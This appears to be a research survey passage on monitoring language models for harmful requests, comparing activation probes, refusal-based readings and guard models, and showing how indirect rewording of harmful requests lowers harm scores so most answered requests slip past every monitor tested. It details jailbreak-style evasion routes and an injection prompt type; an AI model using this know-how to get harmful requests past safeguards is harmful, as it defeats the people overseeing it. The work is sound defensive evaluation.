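The harm and refusal directions also differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, or an angle of about 84 degrees. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. In that model, the harm direction separated harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones by about five standard deviations. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that models from five families have a similar structure.

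A large angle between the harm and refusal directions is weaker evidence that they are separate in a space with thousands of dimensions than it would be in two dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so a value of 0.1 is more overlap than chance would give. The angle also doesn't show why the directions differ. They come from different token positions, which might account for much of the difference.

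*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows how much a fitted direction can depend on the method of extraction. In each of four small chat models, the study fitted two directions at the same layer, using the same harmful and harmless labels. One used the activation at the last template token, as in the work on the refusal direction. The other used the highest value of each activation entry across all the tokens of the request. The two directions were 73 degrees apart on average.

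Both directions still separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99 even when each was applied to activations extracted by the other method. Two perpendicular directions can both separate the same groups. For example, if harmful prompts cluster around (1, 1) and harmless ones around (0, 0), the horizontal and vertical axes each separate them perfectly. Finding a direction that detects harm therefore does not prove that the model uses it.

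Llorente-Saguer then removed the template-token direction from the activations and fitted new detectors. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for detectors that read the last template token, but changed by at most 0.02 for those that used the highest values over the request. This fits the idea of separate signals for harm and refusal, and Llorente-Saguer takes it as support for Zhao and colleagues. He cautions, however, that the two methods may be capturing the same feature in different ways, and that steering experiments are needed to identify what the model uses. The reply-inversion test is therefore better evidence of separation than any of the angles.

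A harm direction read at a single token can also pick up trivial features of the text. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 75 training runs and found that in 71 of them, the instruction's last token explained the scores along the harm direction. The paper therefore stopped using the harm direction as a comparison for refusal. This mistake is easy to make with common test data, because all the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection, end in a full stop, while almost none of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca do. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed the punctuation first.

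### How Latent Guard computes its score

Latent Guard reads the harm signal at the last instruction token and needs no training beyond computing averages. Mishra and colleagues, who reimplemented it, describe using 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. At each layer ℓ, *m*⁺ is the average activation for the first group and *m*⁻ is the average for the second.

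For a new request with activation *h* at that layer, Latent Guard compares directions using cosine similarity:

cos(*h*, *m*) = (*h* · *m*) / (|*h*| |*m*|)

where |*h*| is the length of *h*. Subtracting the similarity to the harmless average from the similarity to the harmful one gives

*d*(ℓ) = cos(*h*, *m*⁺) − cos(*h*, *m*⁻) = (*h* / |*h*|) · (*m*⁺ / |*m*⁺| − *m*⁻ / |*m*⁻|)

The right-hand side shows that this is a difference of means again, with every list of numbers first scaled to length 1. The scaling stops layers with large activations from dominating. Latent Guard then averages over the layers:

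score = [*d*(0) + *d*(1) + … + *d*(*L*)] / (*L* + 1)

and flags the request if the score is zero or higher, which means that it is on average at least as similar to the harmful requests as to the harmless ones.

Suppose a model has three layers of two-dimensional activations, with a harmful average of (4, 3) and a harmless average of (0, 5) at every layer. (In a real model the averages differ from layer to layer.) A request could then score as follows:

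| Layer | Activation of the request | Similarity to harmful average | Similarity to harmless average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (7, 24) | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.16 |
| Second | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.80 | +0.16 |
| Third | (4, 3) | 1.00 | 0.60 | +0.40 |

At the second layer, the similarity to the harmful average is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The average of the three differences is about 0.13, so Latent Guard would flag the request even though it looked harmless at the first layer. Doubling the second layer's activation to (6, 8) would not change the score.

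Two features of the design could let in other signals. First, the term *d*(0) uses the fixed values the model assigns to a token before its first layer, so it depends only on which token ends the request. Second, the two groups differ in both harm and response. The averages alone cannot separate harm from response, so Latent Guard relies on the token position to do so.

Zhao and colleagues tried to weaken the link between harm and refusal by drawing their harmful group from a pool that included harmful requests the model had answered. Mishra and colleagues found that this changed little, because models answer almost none of the requests in the source collections. In 14 of their 15 models, refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful group.

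### The original results

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B on harmful requests that had got past the protected model using adversarial suffixes (strings of text added to break refusal), persuasion or prompt templates. They also included plain harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They describe Latent Guard as competitive overall and sometimes better, especially on persuasion and wrongly refused requests. The largest gap they highlight is for persuasion prompts with Qwen2, where Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time.

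That gap shows that a harm reading can remain high after the model's refusal has failed, but it is weaker evidence about which monitor is better. Every persuasion prompt in the test was harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results on wrongly refused requests only partly address this problem, because they don't show how often Latent Guard would flag harmless requests written in the same persuasive style. The two monitors also used different thresholds, so their false-alarm rates may have differed. Mishra and colleagues later found Latent Guard weaker than Llama Guard 3 on reworded requests at matched false-alarm rates.

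Zhao and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful instructions. This fine-tuning can remove refusals, which would disable any monitor that depends on them. They report that it barely changed the models' internal signal of harm, so Latent Guard kept working.

Llorente-Saguer compared ordinary chat models from four families with their abliterated versions, whose refusal direction had been removed from the weights. Most of the models had about a billion parameters. The AUROC for detecting harm differed by no more than 0.003 between the two versions. Harm was also detectable in the base models, before any training as assistants. These tests used the highest values over the request, so they support the claim that a harm signal persists in general, but not that Latent Guard's particular score does.

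Training can change the direction along which a model represents harm without removing the signal. In three of the families, a harm direction fitted on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model. In Gemma 3, however, the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted on the chat model. An operator who retrains a model would therefore need to test the existing harm direction on the new version, and possibly refit it, even if the model still represents harm as clearly as before.

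## Reading the decision before the reply is written

Reading a model's decision before it replies requires a quantity that rises as the model becomes more likely to refuse. Researchers have taken this quantity from the probabilities of the reply's first words, from an activation's position along the refusal direction, and from probes trained on a record of which requests the model refused.

### The chance that the reply opens with a refusal

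The most literal method is to let the model reply many times and count the refusals. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, drew 100 replies from Llama 2 for each prompt and took the share that opened with a stock refusal phrase. No operator can wait for 100 replies to every request, so they turned to the first-token probabilities, which the model computes anyway. The monitor adds up those of the tokens that usually open a refusal:

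*P*(refuse) ≈ Σ *p*(*t* | request), for *t* in {Sorry, Cannot, I, …}

If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.20, "Cannot" 0.05 and "I" 0.35, the reading is 0.60.

On 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts, refusal counts and single-token scores both classified roughly 75% to 81% correctly at their best thresholds. But with only 1% of benign prompts flagged, counting refusals in 100 replies caught no toxic prompts, while the model's raw score for "I" caught 31%. Llama 2 apparently refused some benign prompts in all 100 replies, which is the highest possible count, so no threshold could flag toxic prompts without also flagging these.

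The right tokens depend on the model. In Llama 3 8B, according to *SDialog* (2025), "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless ones, the likeliest opening was "Here", at only 0.26. But "I" also opens "I'd be happy to help", so a longer phrase is less ambiguous. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability that Llama-3.2-3B begins with "I can't", which is a product over three tokens, or a sum in logarithms:

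log *p*("I can't") = log *p*("I") + log *p*("can" | "I") + log *p*("'t" | "I can")

This phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 replies, but the score ranked requests rather poorly, with an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample.

Hu and colleagues' final detector applies logistic regression to the scores of all possible first tokens. On the ToxicChat test set, it caught 42.5% of toxic prompts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, compared with 5.3% for the original Llama Guard. However, it is a content classifier, because they fitted it to toxicity labels rather than refusal labels. Its weights are consistent with this, since "Sorry" had a weight close to zero, although "Cannot" and "Unable" were in the top 1% of tokens pointing towards toxicity.

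### Projections and behaviour-trained probes

A projection takes the activation *h* at the last template token and measures how far it lies along the refusal direction *r*:

reading = (*h* · *r*) / |*r*|

The value of 7 in the earlier two-dimensional example is such a reading. It isn't a probability, so an operator has to set a threshold using requests whose outcome is known. Like the refusal direction itself, the reading may also partly reflect a judgment of harm.

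A behaviour-trained probe uses the same logistic regression as a content classifier, with different labels. The developer runs the model on a collection of requests, records whether it refuses each one, and fits the probe's weights to estimate the probability of refusal from the activations. If the model refused every harmful request in the collection and answered every harmless one, the two sets of labels are identical, and so are the probes. The developer therefore needs harmful requests that the model answered, harmless ones that it refused, or both.

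Another solution is to keep the request fixed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes sampling 100 replies per model to one prompt in one jailbreak wrapper. In some models, a linear probe on activations from the first ten tokens of the reply could predict whether the model would comply. The harmfulness of the request cannot explain the probe's success, because the request never changed. The words already written might explain part of it. Before the first word, the activations are the same in all 100 runs, so a probe at that point could at best estimate how often the model will refuse.

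In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu also waited for the reply to start, averaging a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's activations over the first eight tokens of the reply. The detector separated harmful replies from refusals with an AUROC of 0.960, but the test set had only 14 harmful replies. Xu considers it difficult to predict the outcome from the prompt alone because the model's decision is not yet fixed.

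### What counts as a refusal

A behaviour-trained probe learns to detect whatever was labelled a refusal in its training data. The easiest way to label replies is phrase matching, which searches for strings such as "I'm sorry". Alternatively, a person or a language model can judge the whole reply. The table applies both methods to invented replies to the fake invoice request. The last column follows the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which classify a reply by whether it contains the harmful specifics.

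| Reply | Phrase matching | Judging the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Refused | Refused |
| "I'm sorry to hear you need this, and fraud is illegal", then usable steps | Refused | Answered |
| A general account of what invoices contain, with nothing about faking one | Answered | Refused |
| "I can help with invoices, but not with faking one." | Answered, if the search covers only stock openings | Refused |

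The hedged reply in the second row causes the most dangerous error. A probe trained on phrase labels would learn to predict a refusal when the model is about to help. Sanitised replies, as in the third row, cause the opposite error and make a model look more compliant than it is. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples from Chinese models, which often answer politically sensitive questions by changing the subject or omitting information, without any stock refusal phrase. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) documents replies like the one in the last row, which start helpfully and decline later.

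Different methods of detecting refusal can give very different results. *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that plan a search, browse the web and write a report. When the agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B, 77% of its replies to harmful questions had no refusal phrase, but a language-model judge gave them an average non-refusal score of 0.10. Safety training can widen this gap. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports models that explicitly refused in at most 1% of replies. Instead, they redirected the user, wrote something that looked helpful but was unusable, or produced broken text.

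Whole-reply judges make mistakes too. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), two judges that agreed with each other matched a human reader on 81 of 89 deliberately difficult replies. In seven of the eight errors, the judges labelled a reply as a refusal when the human considered it compliance. Such errors would hide some of the answered requests that are most useful for training a monitor. Judge models can also decline to label a reply, which left a person to label 34 of 800 replies for *SomaliBench Eval* (2026).

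Some replies are hard to label as compliance or refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* counts an apology followed by general principles as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts answers with disclaimers in a separate class, partial refusal. For harmless requests, simple methods may be enough. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using phrase matching on XSTest because earlier work found that its results there were close to human judgment. Llama Guard 3 usually undercounted over-refusals on XSTest. This is unsurprising, since it was trained to find unsafe text and a needless refusal contains none.

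### SafeSwitch

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built a system, SafeSwitch, around two small neural networks that take the protected model's activations as input. The harm network is a content classifier and estimates the probability that an instruction is harmful. The compliance network estimates the probability that the model will follow it. SafeSwitch multiplies the two:

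*p*(harmful reply) = *p*(harmful instruction) × *p*(compliance)

With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. When the product is above 0.5, SafeSwitch adds trained weights to the model's final layer, which make refusal words more likely and lead the model to explain why it declines. If the model was already likely to refuse, with a compliance probability of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the product is 0.09 and SafeSwitch does not add the weights.

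Han and colleagues describe a harmful reply as a case in which the model fails to recognise malicious intent and complies. But SafeSwitch can only catch requests whose harm is detectable in the model's activations even though the model is about to comply. Its harm network reads only those activations, so if they held no trace of the harm, the network's score would stay low, and so would the product in the formula.

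The harm network is most accurate at the end of the prompt and gets worse once reply tokens are added, because those tokens aren't part of the request. The compliance network improves with a few reply tokens. SafeSwitch therefore takes the harm score before the reply and the compliance score after three tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, this combination predicted harmful replies with an F1 above 90%. Networks on the last few layers already exceeded 85% before the first word of the reply, so Xu's doubts about reading the prompt alone seem too strong. Splitting the task also helped, since a single network trained to predict harmful replies directly scored at least four points lower before the reply.

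The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, and harmless requests that models tend to mistake for harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful answered, original | Harmful answered, SafeSwitch | Harmless answered, original | Harmless answered, SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 6.6% | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 11.1% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% | 9.0% | 74.0% | 54.0% |
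| Ministral-8B | 80.9% | 7.6% | 79.0% | 55.5% |

The drop in harmful answers is large, but SORRY-Bench also supplied training data for both networks and for the added weights. When Han and colleagues trained Llama's added weights only on another collection, TrustLLM, the model still answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests. The share of harmless requests answered also fell considerably, by between 9 and 23.5 percentage points.

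To discourage the networks from learning phrasing, Han and colleagues had GPT-4 write a harmless counterpart to each harmful instruction, with the same sentence structure. For example, a question about poisoning a neighbour's dog became one about desserts for a party. Unlike Schwarz's pairs, which share a topic, these pairs differ in topic, so the networks could still separate them by vocabulary. The networks were generally least accurate in the categories where the model complied most. They also missed a request for an insult about someone's parenting when it came third in a list, after questions about quantum computers and programming.

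### AlignTree

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) combines refusal projections with separate classifiers for harm. It projects the activation of the prompt's final token onto the refusal direction at every layer, which gives 32 numbers for a 32-layer model. It also uses support vector machines, classifiers that can draw a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. Goren and colleagues train one for each layer at each of eight token positions, the first three and the last five. This gives 256 classifiers for a 32-layer model, and they keep the 16 most accurate.

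The resulting 48 numbers go into a random forest of 50 small decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether the projection at layer 14 exceeds some value, and the forest combines the results into one score. Goren and colleagues choose a threshold that strongly favours precision, so that the forest flags few harmless prompts. Since they train the forest to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, AlignTree as a whole is a content classifier whose inputs include readings of the model's decision.

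They also trained versions with only the projections or only the harm classifiers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The malware prompts ask for malicious code, and the injection prompts tell the model to ignore its previous instructions.

| Model and attack | No defence | Projections only | Harm classifiers only | AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, malware | 91 | 89 | 33 | 4 |
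| Qwen2.5-0.5B, injection | 50 | 52 | 46 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, malware | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, injection | 43 | 44 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B, malware | 24 | 21 | 26 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, injection | 50 | 54 | 37 | 40 |

The projections alone barely changed the attack success rate. The small increases are presumably noise, since a filter cannot help an attack. Adding the projections to the harm classifiers made a large difference on malware prompts for the Qwen and Gemma models, and little or none elsewhere. Goren and colleagues attribute the uneven results of the projection-only versions to differences in the models' safety training.

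AlignTree did not increase refusals on four sets of harmless questions, but those questions test everyday reasoning and school science, so few of them resemble a harmful request. AlignTree reduced the success rate of PAIR, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, from 51% to 6% on the Qwen model and from 36% to 10% on Gemma, though AlignTree's training data included other PAIR attacks.

### Models that reason before replying

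A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, and it can decide there whether to refuse or comply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using four open models and 1,946 prompts. They sampled five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain. Replies that followed the same chain were much more alike than replies to the same prompt in general, so the decision forms at least partly during the reasoning.

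In one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output), a single sentence of reasoning could settle the outcome. For a request about identity theft, replies had an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1 when the reasoning began with the model trying to figure out how someone "might commit identity theft", and 0.00 when it began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved towards its decision more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because their outcomes varied with the reasoning; for many other prompts, the outcome never varied. When the outcome does vary, a reading taken before the reasoning starts can only estimate how likely the model is to comply.

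Probes can track a model's compliance decision while the model is still reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained probes only on harmful prompts, with the judged safety of the final reply as the label. Because every prompt was harmful, a probe could not succeed just by telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it could still learn which harmful topics the model tends to refuse. On the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1, probes identified safe replies with an F1 of 69% to 74% across three collections, while the best monitors that used the reasoning text reached 52% to 65%. On a distilled Llama model, the probes led by about six points. They could also predict a reply's safety after 20 sentences of reasoning, up to 50 sentences before the reply.

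Chen and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal from the last-layer activations of Alibaba's QwQ-32B at the token that ends its reasoning. They collected 5,234 replies to jailbreaks, ordinary chat and harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, and a language model labelled 2,728 of the replies as refusals. The probe reached 89.19% accuracy on held-out replies, compared with about 52% for always guessing "refusal". They then used it to examine why research agents help with harmful requests. The model complied with about 10% of harmful questions asked directly. When it was given a role such as planner or writing assistant and a task derived from such a question, it complied 51% to 76% of the time, and its activations moved to the non-refusal side of the probe's boundary.

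They also trained a harm probe, with 91.12% accuracy, and concluded that the writing assistant recognises harm without refusing. The probe's training labels weaken this conclusion, because harmful questions with helpful answers were labelled harmful, while harmful questions that the model had refused were labelled harmless. A high harm score can therefore partly reflect compliance, so it is less surprising to see one alongside a low refusal score.

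In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues tracked a refusal probe's score throughout the chain of thought. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose on harmful prompts, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the reply, where the model closes its reasoning. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small share of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced the success rate of attacks to below 10%.

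They interpret the high plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained their probe on refusals of harmful AdvBench prompts and replies to ordinary UltraChat conversations, so harm and refusal coincided in its training data. The plateau could instead mean that the model recognised the harm without ever leaning towards refusing. Either way, a high score in the middle of the reasoning does not mean the model will refuse, so a monitor of the decision should read the score at the end.

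### Why predicted compliance is not an alarm

Even if a monitor could predict perfectly whether the model will refuse or answer, an alarm on every predicted answer would be useless, because models rightly answer most requests. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 requests are harmless, and the model answers 9,900 of them along with four of the ten harmful ones. The alarm would flag 9,904 requests, only four of which are harmful.

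The operator could instead treat a predicted refusal as a sign of harm. A perfect prediction would then add nothing, since the monitor would flag exactly the requests that the model refuses anyway. Any gain has to come from near-refusals, requests that the model answers despite a noticeable chance of refusing. Hu and colleagues base their method on these, arguing that a toxic prompt raises the probability of refusal even when the model's tendency to be helpful leads it to answer.

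Five invented requests show how far this can go:

| Request | Harmful? | Probability of refusal | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a fake invoice | Yes | 0.97 | Refuses |
| The same with a respectable reason | Yes | 0.30 | Answers |
| "How can I spot a fake invoice?" | No | 0.12 | Answers |
| "What should an invoice include?" | No | 0.02 | Answers |
| Role-play with a crooked bookkeeper | Yes | 0.01 | Answers |

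With a threshold of 0.20, the monitor flags the first two requests. Flagging the persuasive one is useful because the model would usually have answered it. The role-play request has the lowest score because the model is entirely willing to help with it. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag every request in the table. Flagging low scores instead would catch it, but would also flag ordinary questions, such as the one about what an invoice should include.

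A more accurate decision reading would not solve this, because the score for the role-play request is already correct. AlignTree's results fit the same pattern. Without a defense, the small Qwen model answered 91% of malware requests, and a monitor that used only refusal projections still let 89% succeed. How much a decision reading adds depends on how many of the answered requests the model nearly refused. Catching the rest requires a separate harm score, such as the one SafeSwitch multiplies by its prediction of compliance.

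## Rewording a request without changing its intent

A separate harm score can catch requests that the model answers willingly, but only if the score stays high on those requests. Karne tested whether it does by varying explicitness (how openly a request states its aim) while asking for the same thing each time. The study compares content classifiers that use text with ones that use activations, including Latent Guard, whose score is a harm reading. It does not evaluate a decision reading as a monitor.

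### One request in three wordings

Karne used 647 harmful requests from three public collections: Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Claude Opus 5 classified each request's wording as indirect, direct or blunt, kept the original as the version at that level and wrote the other two. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then rated how explicit each version was from 1 to 10 and checked that a helpful answer to each new version would also satisfy the original request. The table shows invented versions of the invoice request, with the average ratings and the number of requests that Google's Gemma-4-31B answered.

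| Wording | Invented example | Average explicitness | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | "For a novel, how might a bookkeeper bill a client for work nobody did?" | 3.3 | 340 (52.6%) |
| Direct | "How do I make a fake invoice?" | 6.2 | 71 (11.0%) |
| Blunt | "Tell me how to forge an invoice so I can cheat a company and get away with it." | 9.1 | 12 (1.9%) |

A version counted as answered if at least one of eight replies complied. Gemma answered only 60 of the requests in their original wording, because the requests in these collections mostly state their aims openly. Of the originals, 335 were blunt, 298 direct and 14 indirect. The flipped requests are the 344 that Gemma refused all eight times in the blunt wording but answered in a softer one. Gemma answered 284 of these only in the indirect version. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered even more, 482 requests in the indirect wording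 compared with 27 in the blunt one. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, report a similar rise in compliance across ten other models after they removed overtly alarming language and kept the intent.

The indirect versions differ from the blunt ones in more than vocabulary, since they can use a story, a hypothetical, a third party or a pretext, and so overlap with jailbreak wrappers. Some of the effect could also come from Claude's style, because Claude wrote 633 of the 647 indirect versions, while more than half of the blunt ones are originals. Length probably doesn't explain the effect. The direct versions are the shortest, with a median of 20 tokens against 32 for blunt and 46 for indirect, but Gemma's compliance rate on them falls between its rates on the other two.

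Two human annotators checked 100 sets, each containing an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of a request. They found that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They ranked all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, where guessing would give 17%. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore well supported, but the one between direct and blunt is not. Every request is a single message in English. Karne dropped 67 of the 714 initial requests, including 29, mostly about biology, that Claude refused to rewrite.

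### Whether an indirect request is milder

An indirect request might be milder than the original, in which case Gemma would be right to answer it and a monitor would be right to let it through. Karne tested this by grading each answer against the original request instead of the indirect version. Two automatic graders, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%). Two people also rated a sample of 200 answers, seeing only the original request. One found that all 198 answers they rated gave the user a usable form of what the original request asked for, and the other found this for 194 of 200.

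These grades settle the objection with respect to the content of the answers, but they do not show that people who use indirect wording usually mean harm. A novelist could sincerely ask the indirect question about the bookkeeper, while few honest people would send the blunt version. An operator could therefore defend a somewhat lower score for indirect wording if the goal is to judge users' intentions, but not if it is to keep certain information from getting out, because the answer contains that information either way.

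### Recall on refused and answered requests

Overall recall can make a guard look far more useful than it is. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests that Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent to the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. Without any guard, only three of those requests had produced a harmful reply, so the blocks could prevent at most three harmful replies.

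Karne measured recall separately for requests that Gemma refused and requests that it answered. Each monitor used one threshold for all three wordings, set to give 1% false alarms on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Both probes were trained on 3,000 labelled prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset built for WildGuard. The linear probe used the last instruction token, and the attention probe used every token. The table covers the indirect versions, of which Gemma refused 307 and answered 340. Its last column counts the flipped requests that the monitor missed in a wording Gemma answered.

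| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused | Recall on answered | Ratio | Flipped requests missed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
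| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The three that use Gemma's activations caught more of the refused requests than any text guard did, but fewer of the answered ones than every text guard except Llama Guard 3. The most informative comparison is between WildGuard and the probes, which share a source of training data. WildGuard had slightly lower recall than the probes on refused requests but more than twice their recall on answered ones. For these requests, access to Gemma's activations made a monitor more likely to fail where Gemma did.

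Two problems make the nearly equal figures for gpt-oss-safeguard less reassuring. On the direct versions, it flagged 78% of refused requests but also 39% of answered ones. Its scores also cluster so close to 1 that numerical noise determines some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

Refused requests could be more severe than answered ones at the same level, so Karne split the indirect results into eight categories of harm. With the four text guards pooled, the ratio stayed above 1 in every category, from 1.13 to 1.88. Requests within a category can still differ in severity, so the change in flag rates across wordings of the same request is cleaner evidence. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones, while Qwen3Guard flagged 99% and 40%.

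The pattern for text guards also held with Qwen3-32B as the protected model, although gpt-oss-safeguard's ratio on indirect requests was 1.0. The best guard missed 195 of Qwen3-32B's 470 flipped requests. Karne did not repeat the tests of probes and Latent Guard on Qwen3-32B, so the finding about activation monitors comes from Gemma alone. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, and suggests that the service's training data contained too few disguised harmful queries.

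### Why AUROC hides the misses

The attention probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on indirect requests but catches only 22% of the ones Gemma answers. Both can be true because AUROC is the average share of harmless prompts that each harmful request outscores, while a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate flags only requests that outscore at least 99% of harmless prompts. If every harmful request outscored exactly 95% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.95 and the monitor would catch none of them.

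Like overall recall, AUROC combines refused and answered requests. The attention probe's overall recall on indirect requests was 45%, about twice its recall on the ones Gemma answered.

A looser threshold helps some monitors catch considerably more flipped requests, but it also flags more ordinary prompts. With 10% of ordinary prompts flagged, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 flipped requests, although Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which is closer to what operators can accept, WildGuard missed 298 and Qwen3Guard missed all 344.

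The results also depend on which ordinary prompts are used to set the threshold. When Karne set the 1% threshold on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, the attention probe missed 328 flipped requests instead of 259, and the ratio of its recall on refused requests to its recall on answered requests rose from 3.2 to 11.3.

### Combining several monitors

Operators often run several monitors and block a request if any of them flags it. Karne combined WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard this way, with each monitor's threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The pair missed 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone, but it flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At that false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. Holding the pair to 1% required stricter thresholds for both monitors, and the pair then missed 163. At 1%, none of the 21 possible pairs missed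 fewer requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

Averaging the two monitors' scores worked better for one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which then missed 133. Averaging did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone for the other 20 pairs. Pairs that included Llama Guard 3 did especially badly because its low scores pulled down the average.

Karne explains these results by saying that the monitors miss the same requests. If two monitors failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be

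344 × (missed by A / 344) × (missed by B / 344)

Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests than the formula predicts for independent failures, though often only slightly more. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard at the stricter thresholds, the formula predicts 149 misses, and the pair missed 163. Even if their failures had been independent, the pair would have barely improved on gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Much of the problem comes from sharing the false-alarm allowance between monitors that are all weak on these requests, and overlapping failures add to it.

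Safeguards can fail on the same requests simply because some requests are easy to get a model to answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, accounting for how easily the unprotected model complied removed 71% of the association between failures.

### Softer wording lowers the harm reading

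Karne next looked for the cause inside the models. For Gemma's harm reading, he measured how far a request's activation at the last instruction token lay along Latent Guard's harm direction, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. He built similar readings inside two text guards. The table combines his figures for refused and answered requests into one average per wording.

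| Model | Blunt | Direct | Indirect | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Every column uses the same requests, so the drop from left to right comes from the rewording. Among the indirect versions, the average harm reading was 1.2 for requests Gemma answered and 3.1 for those it refused. Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1 lies between these averages, which explains why it caught 66% of the refused requests and 24% of the answered ones. Mishra and colleagues also found that persuasive framing made Latent Guard worse at ranking harmful requests in all 15 of their models, but a probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class avoided that drop.

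Gemma's refusal reading, taken at the last template token, also fell. For the 284 requests that Gemma answered only in indirect form, the harm reading fell by 2.4 standard deviations between the direct and indirect versions, and the refusal reading fell by 5.0. The jailbreaks described by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, weaken refusal but leave the judgment of harm in place. For many indirect requests, the harm reading is low to begin with.

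Karne reports that the refusal reading exceeded its own 1% threshold on 94% of the indirect requests the model refused and 27% of those it answered. Karne does not score the reading as a monitor alongside the other seven, but the 27% suggests that it would catch about as few answered requests as Latent Guard. The comparison is also an imperfect test of reading the model's decision, because Karne built the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts instead of refused and answered ones.

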